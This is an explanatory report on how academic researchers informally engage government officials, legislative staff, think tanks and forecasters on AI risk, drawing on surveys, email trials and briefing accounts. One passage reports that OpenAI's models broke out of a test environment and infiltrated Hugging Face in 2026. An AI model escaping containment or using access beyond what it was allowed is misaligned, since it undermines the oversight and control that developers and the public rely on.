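# How academic researchers engage informally with government policy staff and forecasters on AI risk

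## Who takes part and what counts as informal contact

Informal engagement is contact between a researcher and policy staff or forecasters outside any formal procedure such as a hearing, a consultation, a contract or a committee seat. Policy staff are the civil servants, political advisers and legislators' aides who prepare decisions for others to make. Forecasters put explicit probabilities on future events. AI risk means the possibility of serious harm from advanced AI systems, including through misuse, loss of control and large-scale accidents. Much of what governments hear from academics about AI risk comes informally, through emails, conversations over coffee and comments on drafts. Nobody counts these exchanges. The evidence about them comes from surveys of officials, interviews with researchers, journalism and people's accounts of their own work. The more careful surveys and interviews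 mostly concern fields other than AI.

### Formal and informal channels

Formal channels have written rules about who takes part. Legislative committees invite witnesses to hearings and publish their testimony. Ministries open consultations that anyone may answer before the deadline. Departments commission research by contract and appoint members of advisory committees. They also host researchers on secondment. Arnold's *How government works with academia* gives the example of Lisa Scullion, a University of Salford professor who spent half her time for 18 months at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions.

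Contact is informal when no set procedure governs it, whatever the tone of the meeting. A slide presentation to two officials who asked for it by email is therefore informal, even if it is stiff, and a relaxed chat inside an advisory committee is still formal.

Officials seem to regard informal advice as normal. For *Sir Humphrey and the professors*, Talbot and Talbot (2014) surveyed all 4,312 members of Britain's senior civil service and received 340 usable responses. Of these respondents, 67% thought academics should act as informal advisers, slightly more than the 62% who favoured a formal role. Half said they reached academic work through existing relationships. These figures may well be too high, because the response rate was only 8% and officials with no interest in academics had little reason to respond, though Talbot and Talbot saw no obvious sign of such a bias.

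A private exchange can turn into a formal one. Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes describe an example in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, written around 2021 for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a University of Cambridge group that studies threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Researchers at the centre spotted a weakness in the negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and asked an expert on the process what could realistically change. They then talked privately with the parties to learn what each expected, which built some trust. A workshop followed under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The researchers wrote up the workshop in several versions for different readers and formally submitted the report to the convention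 for circulation. Someone who saw only that document would not know that it began with private talks.

Contact can also start formally and become informal later. When the House of Lords, the UK's upper chamber, published an open call for evidence on AI, researchers at the Cambridge centre responded with a joint paper. Whichever colleague knew the subject then handled each follow-up query, and the researchers later held workshops with other institutions.

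Rios Rojas and colleagues drew on a survey of nine of the centre's experts, interviews with six, and a focus group of 26, plus input from one policymaker and one knowledge broker (someone who matches researchers with policy staff and helps them understand each other). Because all six of their cases are successes, they are good evidence of how contact can unfold but can't show how often it fails.

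### The main forms

For *Getting Research to the Policy Table* (2015), Otten, Dodson and colleagues interviewed 18 American public health researchers who were unusually active in engaging with policymakers. They divided direct contact into unsolicited contact, which the researcher starts, and solicited contact, which the official starts. Either side can start most of the forms of contact described below.

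- An unsolicited email, often with a short paper attached. The Cambridge researchers used cold emails, along with the surgeries at which British members of parliament meet constituents, to find allies for a new cross-party parliamentary group on future generations. They had a standard template and adjusted it to each recipient's interests.
- A call to check a claim. An aide has a sentence in a speech or memo and wants to know whether it is true.
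- Comments on a draft. Some of the public health researchers had reviewed bills before publication.
- A small off-the-record briefing, usually for a handful of staff who can ask basic questions without an audience.
- A mentoring pair, in which one researcher and one official meet several times over some months and learn how the other works. A knowledge broker often makes the match.
- A private memo: a few pages that answer one question, written for the official's own use.

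Some kinds of informal contact take much more time than others. A call takes minutes, but mentoring can take hours of both people's time before either knows whether it was worthwhile.

### The four groups on the other side

The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reviews the long-standing idea that researchers and policymakers form "two communities". In this view, researchers add complexity and put off conclusions, while people in politics want a plain lesson that leads to action. The council judged the idea crude but partly true. It is even cruder for AI risk, where a researcher may deal with at least four kinds of people.

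Civil servants write the briefings, option papers and draft rules that ministers or agency heads use to make decisions. McAlary, Grama and Sigdel (2026) drew on more than 30 interviews for *Government and academia*, a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. They call civil servants "time-poor" and describe a growing appetite, especially since the Covid pandemic, for quick summaries of evidence instead of long research papers. Even when departments buy research, they tend to want it within three to six months, according to Arnold, while academics are used to projects that last years. The senior officials who responded to Talbot and Talbot valued general expertise at least as highly as specific research. A researcher who can summarise the views across a whole field may therefore be more useful to them than one with a new result.

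On AI in particular, officials may prefer numbers, and proposals that fit existing rules. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) report this view in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, based on a British workshop of 13 people, four of them from regulators. Participants thought the AI safety community had influenced governments by offering measurable tests, concrete steps such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and small additions to current frameworks. The account is plausible, but it is the retrospective view of one small, invited group.

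Legislative staff draft bills and amendments, prepare questions for hearings and brief an elected member, usually while covering several other subjects. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recalls that the typical request was "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. These staff need enough technical knowledge to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. Their deadlines follow the political calendar. Otten and colleagues heard that requests for evidence often come in the middle of a controversy, when researchers can feel unprepared and caught off guard by other people's agendas.

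Think tanks publish reports and model proposals, and many also bring policy staff together. Hammond's foundation trains mid-career staff and co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Think tanks choose most of their own subjects, so they can give one topic more time than an aide can, though they too want to publish while a decision is still open. They want researchers to provide technical substance and check their drafts, and in return they offer access to officials the researchers have never met. Researchers lose some control over their work, since a think tank will condense it and fit it to its own argument.

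Forecasting organisations collect explicit probabilities from experts or skilled generalists, and combine or score them. They produce estimates with reasons attached, for instance of the chance that a specified kind of AI accident happens before a specified date. A forecasting exercise has an opening and a closing date, so academics have more time to think than when a legislator's office phones. The organisers want the academic's estimate and reasoning, and sometimes help in wording the question. These estimates may later reach officials. Rios Rojas and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to say clearly when a figure is an estimate, so that nobody in government mistakes it for the output of a quantitative analysis.

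### Three ways of using research

The usual terms for how officials use research go back to Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied the question in the 1970s. People now commonly distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

Instrumental use means that research changes a specific decision. Rios Rojas and colleagues list the creation of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, among the results of their own centre's advice, which would be an AI example if their account is right. Weiss thought such cases were uncommon. AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions she thought had to be met together. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, well supported, understandable and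 suited to the circumstances, and they must reach those people while they are still deciding. They must also not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect all this routinely. The National Research Council cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

Conceptual use means that research changes how staff understand a problem. Conaway, a former state education official in Massachusetts, quotes Weiss's 1977 observation that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". For AI, the clearest candidate is the idea that advanced systems belong among the catastrophic risks a state should prepare for. In a submission to the UK's national assessment of university research, the Cambridge centre credited its own work with raising the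 attention that governments and AI businesses pay to existential risk.

Weiss wrote that this process could bring "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment, because simplified and mistaken ideas spread too. Pi and colleagues similarly worry that words such as "memory", "reasoning" and "agency" may lead officials to credit AI systems with human qualities and so misjudge what the systems can do.

Symbolic use means that officials cite research to support a decision they have already made. For example, a government that has settled on light regulation might cite a good benchmark score as proof that the models are safe. Benchmark scores are well suited to this purpose because, according to a complaint noted by Pi and colleagues, people present them as progress on safety when the tests miss credible risks. Weiss called using evidence to support or attack a proposal "tactical", and other scholars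 reserved "symbolic" for collecting information with no intention of taking it seriously. The National Research Council is less pessimistic about such use than most scientists are, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore.

The categories blur in practice, and officials often can't say which kind of use they made of a study. The distinction still matters for informal contact because few conversations happen just as a well-defined decision is pending. Their most likely effect is therefore conceptual, and Conaway points out that conceptual use is by far the hardest to observe.

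### Why AI risk invites informal contact

Weiss described ideas that filtered into government over a long time, but AI policy often moves in days. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* covers one such stretch in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. On 14 September, the day Congress returned, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The House of Representatives had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign.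 A phone call with a researcher could have helped a House aide that week, whereas a journal article about the breakout would have needed months of peer review.

Governments also lack people who can judge the technology for themselves. The US Congress is the best-described case. In 1972 it created an Office of Technology Assessment, which had a politically balanced board of legislators and produced some 750 reports in 23 years at the request of committee heads. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, recounts how Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed it in 1995. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, set up a science and technology team to take on the old office's mission. That team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that it is "better than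 nothing" but not a full replacement.

Company briefings fill much of the gap. Moran cites a count in which six large technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. He writes for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that wants the old office back, and most of the people who describe the shortage also favour more staff or sell some remedy for it, but the basic facts don't depend on them. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) draws on an internal Senate message listing the three chat assistants that staff may use. The list leaves out agentic tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out tasks on their own and are central to the debate over regulation. Aides who can't try these tools at work have to ask people who have used them. The Senate restricts the tools for data security, and even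 critics of the policy accept that the danger is real.

The shortage varies by country. The UK has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can hire specialists. Germany kept its equivalent of the American office and had a parliamentary study of generative AI ready six months after ChatGPT launched. Researchers in Germany and London will more often meet officials who know the subject, and presumably spend less time explaining the basics.

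Experts also disagree about how serious the risks are and what to do about them, so reading one paper doesn't settle much. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, argues that lawmakers don't need deep expertise but do need to know which academics and industry experts to trust. Private conversations help with this because an official can ask why two specialists differ, and a specialist can admit doubts she might not volunteer at a hearing. But the official may hear from only one circle. Pi and colleagues found little disagreement at their workshop because, they said, most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory and few were building AI tools.

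### Academics and advocates

Many of the people who brief officials on AI risk work for non-profits, think tanks or campaigns rather than universities, and seeking out policy staff is part of their job. An advocate can follow a bill full time, knows the procedure, and usually has a position to advance, which officials know and allow for. An academic isn't trying to pass a bill, so she can more easily say that a finding is weak or helps the other side, but she has less time and often knows less about how decisions are made.

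A researcher's employer may not reward policy work. One researcher who spoke to Otten et al. warned junior staff that time spent on policymakers could count against them at promotion, because committees would see it as time taken from grants and papers. Another left political tactics to others and thought strong research was the best thing they could contribute. Rios Rojas et al. list similar drawbacks for their Cambridge colleagues: less time for research, advice that nobody uses, credit that is hard to claim, and fellowship applications that have a space for peer-reviewed publications but none for policy work. They still recommend working with policymakers. They say small jobs done well can "snowball" into larger ones, and they consider a conversation worthwhile if it raises awareness, even without a traceable outcome.

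The two roles overlap. The Cambridge centre's submission to the national research assessment credited its "research and lobbying activity", and Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest that staff work out among themselves where science advocacy ends and lobbying begins. Universities also have their own motives. The next UK assessment, in 2029, will give engagement and impact 25% of the marks, and better marks bring more research income. McAlary and colleagues warn that some academics' approaches to government serve mainly to raise the profile of a researcher or institution, and offer work that officials may not need.

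## Choosing whom to approach and getting a first meeting

An academic who wants to talk to government about AI risk can write to a civil servant, a minister's political adviser, a legislator's aide or someone at a think tank. She can write cold or ask somebody to introduce her. The evidence on whom to choose comes mostly from interviews with officials, many of them in public health. The evidence on cold emails is better, because several American teams have run randomised experiments on legislators, one of them about AI policy.

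### Civil servants, advisers, legislative staff and think tanks

For *Identifying Trustworthy Experts* (2012), Haynes, Derrick and colleagues asked 26 Australian policymakers how they find researchers and decide which to trust. Eighteen were middle- or high-ranking civil servants, four were current or former ministers or premiers, and four were ministerial advisers. All had worked on health policy in New South Wales or Victoria. Haynes and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to influence policy usually do best to work with civil servants.

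Civil servants were more willing than ministers and advisers to hear from a researcher they didn't know. They work at every stage of policy, on everything from small programme improvements to new legislation. They also brief the minister about researchers who get a meeting, so a researcher who bypasses them still depends on what they write. One civil servant found it extremely frustrating when researchers went straight to the minister, because the department then had to guess what the researchers would say. This official thought it would have been better to plan the meeting together.

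This advice is sensible, but the study doesn't prove it, because Haynes and colleagues did not measure whether approaching civil servants changed more policy than other approaches did. They found interviewees by asking influential public health researchers to name policymakers who had used research, so nearly everyone they interviewed had some history with academics, and the average official may be harder to reach.

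Civil servants are the natural choice when a government already has a team working on the researcher's subject. An official drafting guidance on how companies should test their AI models, for example, can use a comment on testing methods straight away. But civil servants can't easily pursue an idea that ministers have rejected, and they change jobs often. Haynes and colleagues give this turnover as one reason not to rely on personal relationships alone.

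Political advisers are closer to the minister and can raise an idea the same day, but they are hard to reach. Two of the four advisers in the Australian study avoided unsolicited meetings with researchers. One adviser said that if an unknown academic called, they couldn't tell what standing the academic had or whether to trust the advice. Advisers and ministers also relied heavily on the news. Six of the eight identified experts by their media profile, and one adviser had no idea how else to find one. An adviser is therefore a realistic first contact for a researcher who has a mutual acquaintance or has recently been in the press, but probably not for anyone else.

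Legislative staff are the obvious people to contact when a bill or hearing is coming up, and their addresses are usually public. But Noveck (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, including requests for tours and for help with personal problems. Committee staffs are also about 40% smaller than they once were, so an aide may never see a researcher's email, even if it offers exactly what the aide wants.

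Think tanks are often the easiest to approach because their staff look for technical help, but a think tank may be associated with a political side. The politicians in the Australian study generally wanted to avoid ideological advice, whether from a person or an institution. But when they thought their own department was partisan, they consulted think tanks with a known leaning to hear the other side. An official who meets a researcher through a think tank may assume she shares its politics.

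A researcher can approach more than one of these groups. One Australian civil servant doubted that a single researcher with good contacts could sway a large policy, because a proposal has to get past so many people. Haynes and colleagues recommend building relationships with several kinds of policymaker, as well as professional bodies and other researchers who already work with government. That takes time, so a junior academic with a few hours a month might reasonably start with one civil servant whose job covers her subject.

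### What officials look for in a researcher

More than four fifths of the Australian civil servants said they would find a new researcher mainly through people they knew. They would ask colleagues in their own department first, and then officials in other states, academics they had worked with and professional associations. A third also looked for interesting people at conferences. Nobody mentioned a formal procedure. One official could put together a committee within a few days from the names on earlier ones.

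Officials can find researchers quickly through people they already know, but this keeps bringing up the same names. Several officials complained that their branch always heard from the same researchers, often ones who worked nearby. Branches that advertised research contracts openly had the same problem, because officials encouraged people they already knew to apply. Haynes and colleagues point out that newcomers who arrive by recommendation are likely to share the views of whoever recommended them. In AI risk, where many specialists know each other and disagree with people outside their circle, an official could consult five experts who all hold the same opinion. A researcher can counter this by recommending a well-informed person who disagrees with her.

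Once they had found a researcher, the policymakers judged whether she was trustworthy. Haynes and colleagues sort what they heard under three headings that earlier scholars of trust had used:

- Competence, which includes a good academic reputation but also practical sense, an understanding of how government works, and the ability to explain things.
- Integrity, meaning that the researcher is independent and reports research faithfully, including the parts that don't help her case.
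- Benevolence, meaning that she supports the aim of the policy enough to stay with it, or at least not attack it publicly, when the compromises begin.

The politicians interviewed liked titles and famous universities, partly because they might need to cite the expert in public. Civil servants often wanted someone for a specific job behind the scenes, so a particular skill or a record of delivering on time could matter more than rank. This is encouraging for a junior researcher who can, say, evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities. But more than half of all interviewees also valued people who could explain how a narrow point fits into the whole field, and all the politicians and two thirds of the civil servants preferred researchers who understood government.

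Half the politicians and a third of the civil servants were scathing about researchers who arrived "with guns blazing", especially those who made wild predictions. People who work on AI risk are especially likely to draw this complaint, because much of what they study has never happened. A first email that sets out one finding, how certain it is and which decision it bears on will probably do better than one that opens with human extinction. This advice is inferred from public health, however, and officials who have followed the AI incidents of 2026 may find alarming claims easier to believe than they would have a few years ago.

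### More activity, more confusion

British officials described similar habits to McAlary and colleagues, whose July 2026 study for the Institute for Government combined desk research with interviews of current and former senior officials, academics and knowledge brokers. In the study, the term "expert networks" covers personal contacts, university directories and the membership of learned societies. Officials value these networks highly, particularly when developing policy under pressure. An official who already knows the right person can skip the search and talk through a half-formed idea before starting formal work.

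Access to such networks is uneven. Civil servants often have more reason to avoid risk than to talk to outsiders, according to McAlary and colleagues, who want departments to give staff the time and permission to build contacts. They also want a quick way to give academics basic security clearance for a particular project. Such clearance could matter for AI risk, where an official may be unable to explain what she needs to know without revealing something sensitive.

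Universities have put a lot of money and staff into reaching officials. A 2022 mapping exercise found at least 46 UK university bodies set up to engage with policy, and more have opened since. The Universities Policy Engagement Network, which coordinates this work, now has over 120 member institutions. Research England, a public funder of universities, has awarded it £5.9 million, after giving £3.9 million to an earlier project that ran from 2020 to 2024.

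Officials can find all this help confusing. Universities compete, so they set up similar schemes, and an official who wants one clear way in may find several and not know which to use. McAlary and colleagues accept that some duplication is necessary because regions and policy areas have different needs. They blame government too, since departments launch schemes of their own without deciding what they want from academics. Interviews can't show how much good advice officials miss as a result, but the complaint is believable. As an easy precaution, a researcher can ask her university's policy team whether a colleague is already in touch with a department before she writes to it.

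She can also check the department's "areas of research interest", a list of questions on which it would like evidence. All the main British ministries have published such lists, often presenting them as a way to start conversations. The Department for Work and Pensions also holds events around the country and a monthly seminar that some of its analysts volunteer to organise. A researcher who quotes one of these questions in her email at least shows why she is writing to that department.

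Some of the lists are out of date, and departments often use them for long-term needs because they don't want to publicise gaps in their knowledge of politically sensitive matters. A current worry about an AI model might therefore never appear on one. The lists also often don't make clear whether a department wants new research or a summary of what already exists. A 2024 study that McAlary and colleagues cite found that 81% of the published areas matched at least one existing grant from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body. In many cases, then, it is more useful for a researcher to offer an hour explaining existing work than to propose a new study.

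### Introductions through a broker

A knowledge broker can introduce a researcher to an official so that the researcher doesn't have to write to a stranger. The broker asks the official what she wants to know, finds someone who might be able to answer, and asks both whether they would like to meet. When they meet, the official already has a question, and someone she trusts has vouched for the researcher. Both were among the things the Australian advisers found missing when a stranger called.

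The Centre for Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge, which is separate from the university's centre for existential risk, runs a policy fellowship in which an official brings a set of questions to the university and has a series of one-to-one meetings with researchers. The centre also leads the Evidence Exchange, a group of institutions that began work in 2026 with £3.75 million of public money. The group plans to give officials more opportunities to spend time with researchers, and to run policy labs and "hackathons" in which officials and researchers work on a problem together.

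The official is the fellow in this arrangement, so the researcher doesn't need to apply for anything or leave her job. She needs the broker to know what she can talk about. An academic who studies how AI agents behave on a shared network, for example, could send the broker a short, plain description of her work, with two or three questions she could help an official answer. The meeting may well cover something outside her latest paper, which suits officials who want a broad view of the field.

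Pairing schemes match one researcher with one official or legislator, and usually have each spend time in the other's workplace. Both pairing and mentoring take more time than a fellowship meeting, and a poor match matters more because each person has only one partner. They suit researchers who want to learn how government works at least as much as those with a finding to share. An email introduction would be quicker for making a single urgent point about a bill.

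There is little hard evidence on whether British schemes like these produce lasting contacts. McAlary and colleagues say that departments have missed chances to evaluate and learn from their own ad hoc schemes. The best test is a randomised trial in the United States of a matching scheme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. Brokers can also narrow the range of academics officials meet, as officials' own networks do. They will tend to call on academics who have already made a good impression, and a researcher at a university without a policy team is less likely to meet a broker.

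Directories are meant to help academics choose whom to approach. *Overton Engage* (Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues, 2026) describes a free database of public invitations for academics to contribute to policy. Most entries are areas of research interest or consultations, with fewer fellowships, internships and events. The software represents the meaning of each opportunity's description and of academic papers' abstracts as lists of numbers. It then finds papers whose numbers are close to the opportunity's and ranks researchers by how often and how closely their papers match.

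Of the 5,059 British opportunities that Wincott and colleagues analysed, 97.3% had at least one high-confidence match with a paper from a British university. A match shows only that someone has written about a similar topic, not that the paper answers the official's question or that its author would be good in a meeting. Coverage is much better for the UK than for other countries, and Wincott and colleagues warn that the pattern may reflect how they collected the entries.

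The directory can still help with informal contact because its entries include contact details. A researcher who finds a consultation on, say, AI in critical infrastructure can see which body is responsible and ask for a short conversation. The directory is less useful for finding the earliest discussions, which rarely come with a public invitation.

### Emailing legislators about AI

Many researchers will have no broker or mutual acquaintance and will send an email instead. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what makes legislators respond to emails about AI policy. In late 2021 they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators' offices across the entire United States.

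Each legislator's office received one of six versions of an email, chosen at random. The versions combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing AI. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only background about the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, some emails emphasised economic and geopolitical competition, and others social and ethical effects. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

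Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference was too small to show that stories work better, so they concluded that the two did equally well. They had thought there were good reasons to expect legislators to favour expert information on such a technical subject. The ethical framing also did as well as the economic one with legislators of both parties.

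These percentages are relative, and both the abstract and Schiff and Schiff's London School of Economics article about the experiment leave out the underlying rates, which matter to someone deciding whether to send emails. If 3 in 100 offices had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would mean about 4 in 100, or one more office for every hundred emails. If 30 in 100 had responded, it would mean about ten more.

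Other figures suggest that the true rate was nearer the low end. In December 2021 the same team invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 129 offices took part, about 2%, and describes this response rate as typical. Answering a survey takes more effort than clicking a link, so the click rate may have been somewhat higher.

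The comparison group also makes the result less surprising. Offices in that group received a link to an organisation's website, while the others were offered a story or a fact sheet about AI. It makes sense that more people wanted to read about AI than about a think tank they might never have heard of. The experiment does give researchers good reason to send something substantial and not to worry that a story will look unserious. It doesn't show that either a story or a fact sheet changed anyone's mind.

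Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more. Some American states have many full-time legislative staff, while others have legislatures that meet for only a month a year and may have nobody to read an email. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were also more likely to respond. A researcher with time for only a few states might therefore look for well-staffed legislatures that are new to the subject. But as Schiff and Schiff recognise, the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most.

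The experiment was run about a year before ChatGPT's release, and legislators' interest in AI has changed a lot since then. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022. In Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, a podcast from an American think tank, the researcher Heonuk Ha describes a later boom in AI bills in Congress, which has also considered a moratorium on state regulation. Few legislators now need an email to learn that AI is important. They are also likely to receive many more emails about it, so a general fact sheet that seemed new in 2021 might go unread today, though it would take a new experiment to confirm this.

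AI has also become more partisan. When Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators in 2021 and 2022, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Jacobson and colleagues argue that lobbying has since become better organised and the parties have begun to divide over stronger rules. Even in the survey, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to.

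Academics fared better with both parties. The survey grouped them with think tanks, and both Republicans and Democrats ranked that category second out of seven on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition. Jacobson and colleagues also compare two Colorado bills. No academics testified on a 2021 bill about AI in insurance, which passed on a party-line vote. Six academics supported a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. The bills differed in many other ways, so the academics' support may not explain those votes. Still, the survey gives a researcher some reason to write to offices of both parties, not only the one she expects to agree with her.

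### Subject lines, committees and personal stories

*Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four of the email trials that teams at Pennsylvania State University have run, in which researchers sent fact sheets about Covid-19, police violence and domestic violence to state legislators and to state and federal staff. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee helped most often. Choosing by committee takes some thought for AI risk, because different committees may deal with cyberattacks, biological weapons and consumer protection. A researcher who studies how AI could help people make pathogens may do better with the health committee than with the technology committee.

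Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports on five trials of emails about substance use. In the first two, more people clicked on the fact sheet when the sender described her own experience of substance use or her reasons for studying it. In later trials the sender told someone else's story, and recipients were less likely to open the email, reply to it or click on the fact sheet.

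This seems to contradict Schiff and Schiff, whose stories about other people did well. The results probably differ because the teams compared their stories with different things. Penn State's comparison email gave the same information without a story, whereas Schiff and Schiff's gave neither a story nor information about AI. A story about someone else may work better than an email with neither, but worse than a plain account of the research. A sentence on why the researcher herself began to worry about AI is probably the safer choice, though none of the emails in these trials were about AI risk.

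Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, give the absolute rates missing from the AI experiment. In March and April 2021, a university researcher emailed 6,509 state legislators twice about child maltreatment from his university account. Each email linked to a one-page brief and ended by offering a consultation. Overall, 18.7% of recipients opened the email, 3.2% clicked on the brief and 0.3% asked for a consultation.

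The email had three versions. In the first mailing, 22.8% of legislators opened the version with figures for their own state and estimates of what maltreatment cost it, 14.8% opened the version with state figures but no costs, and 18.5% opened the one with national figures. The gap between 22.8% and 14.8% is eight extra openings per hundred emails, but it sounds larger as a relative increase. Purtle and colleagues report an increase of 42.6%, because they divide the gap by the average of the two rates. Dividing by the lower rate, as most people would, gives 54%.

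Even that gain in openings is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues randomised whole states, so that legislators in the same state would not compare different emails. Legislators in one state tend to resemble each other, so the trial had something closer to 50 independent observations than 6,509. When the analysis allowed for this, the difference in openings was no longer statistically significant. The email with costs also raised openings only among Democrats, and had no effect on clicks or requests for a consultation.

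### Why a click is weak evidence

The Purtle trial shows the main problem with measuring engagement by openings and clicks. A better subject line can get more people to open an email without getting more of them to do anything else. Some trials, such as Penn State's *Getting racial equity research into the hands of policymakers*, test only whether one subject line leads to more openings than another. That is a fair way to compare subject lines, but openings are a poor guide to whether officials want to talk to the sender.

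Purtle and colleagues also could not tell whether a legislator or a staff member had clicked. It might have been an intern clearing the inbox, or security software that checks links automatically. Someone may open an email because the sender's name looks like a constituent's, then close it on finding a research summary. A person who clicks may read one line and disagree with it. Counting clicks can also miss interest, since a busy aide might learn everything she needs from the email and never open the attachment.

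Replies are better evidence because they take the official some effort, but they can be mere politeness. They may also become harder to get. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports on a Cornell University experiment in which more than 7,100 state legislators received letters written by people or by a predecessor of GPT-4. The legislators could not tell which were which. A fluent, personalised email used to show that the sender had made an effort. Software can now produce thousands of them, so a mutual acquaintance or a reference to a recent conversation may count for more.

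*Increasing the reach of science using tailored and targeted messages* (Scott and Pugel, 2022) describes tailored emails as a "foot in the door", not a strategy in themselves. Scott and Pugel have both worked on email research at Penn State, so they have no obvious reason to play down what emails can do. They advise using a message to begin a relationship, so it makes sense for researchers to ask for something that could lead to one, such as a 15-minute call about a named bill, rather than just attach a paper.

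### An illustrative example

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher sends 120 cold emails to policy staff whose jobs involve AI. Twelve reply, six meet her, and two of those six want to meet again. She counts second meetings because an official who agrees to one presumably found the first worthwhile. A colleague with better contacts gets ten introductions instead of sending cold emails.

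| Step | Cold emails | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 120 | 10 |
| Replies | 12 | 8 |
| First meetings | 6 | 6 |
| Second meetings | 2 | 2 |

Cold emailing loses most people at the first step, since 108 of the 120 never answer. If a better subject line raised replies by a third, from 12 to 16, she could expect eight first meetings and two or three second ones. She would gain about as much by preparing better for the six first meetings she already has. If half of them led to another meeting, instead of a third, she would have three second meetings from the same 120 emails.

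Her colleague, by contrast, gets replies from eight of the ten people and meetings with six, but only two of those six want a second meeting. He loses more people at that step than at any other, so he should work on making the first meetings more useful to officials. More introductions would also help, but each one uses up some of a contact's goodwill, and the contact may stop making them if officials find the meetings a waste of time.

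The one-in-ten reply rate may be too high. In the Purtle trial, 0.3% of recipients asked for a consultation, and at that rate it would take 4,000 emails to get 12 requests. But that was a mass mailing to legislators, most of whom were probably not working on the subject at the time. A short note to an official who is writing a paper on exactly that question should do better, although none of these experiments measured how much better.

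## Holding the conversation and keeping the relationship

Once an official agrees to meet, a researcher may get five minutes in a crowded room, a half-hour call or 45 minutes in an office. No experiment has tested how best to use that time. The fullest descriptions of meetings about AI risk come from two non-profit employees reporting on their own efforts. The evidence on why officials keep calling some researchers for years is broader, but it comes from health policy.

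### Two first-hand accounts

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the roughly 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus had with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus, who writes under a pen name, worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and had little policy experience. He was helping the centre respond to a US government agency's request for comments on AI accountability, and he wanted to know what people in Congress would think of his ideas. He first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, most of whom had never spoken to congressional staff. Several encouraged him to hold the meetings, and one prominent person told him not to.

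He got his meetings by sending a short mass email to staff who covered technology. In it he explained where he worked, what the centre did and that he was writing a response to the agency. He planned a few meetings and arranged more when those went well.

Most of the people Orpheus met were legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies built the most advanced systems. Some asked about extinction, others about deepfakes, and others how the US could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many wanted to see draft legislation. About one office in ten was considering its own bill or a central role in someone else's. Orpheus found about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation, or roughly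 one for every 15 meetings. He thinks most of the trip's value came from finding them.

If he did it again, he would bring a draft bill, business cards and a one-page summary, which he only began carrying halfway through. He would also make the centre's response, which ran to more than 20 pages, much shorter. And he would say more about losing control of AI, which he had usually mentioned as one danger in a longer list.

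The British account comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could outcompete humanity. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes briefing more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff alone. She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to others cold, and more accepted than she had expected. She kept writing to people who hadn't answered, and tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague she should see next.

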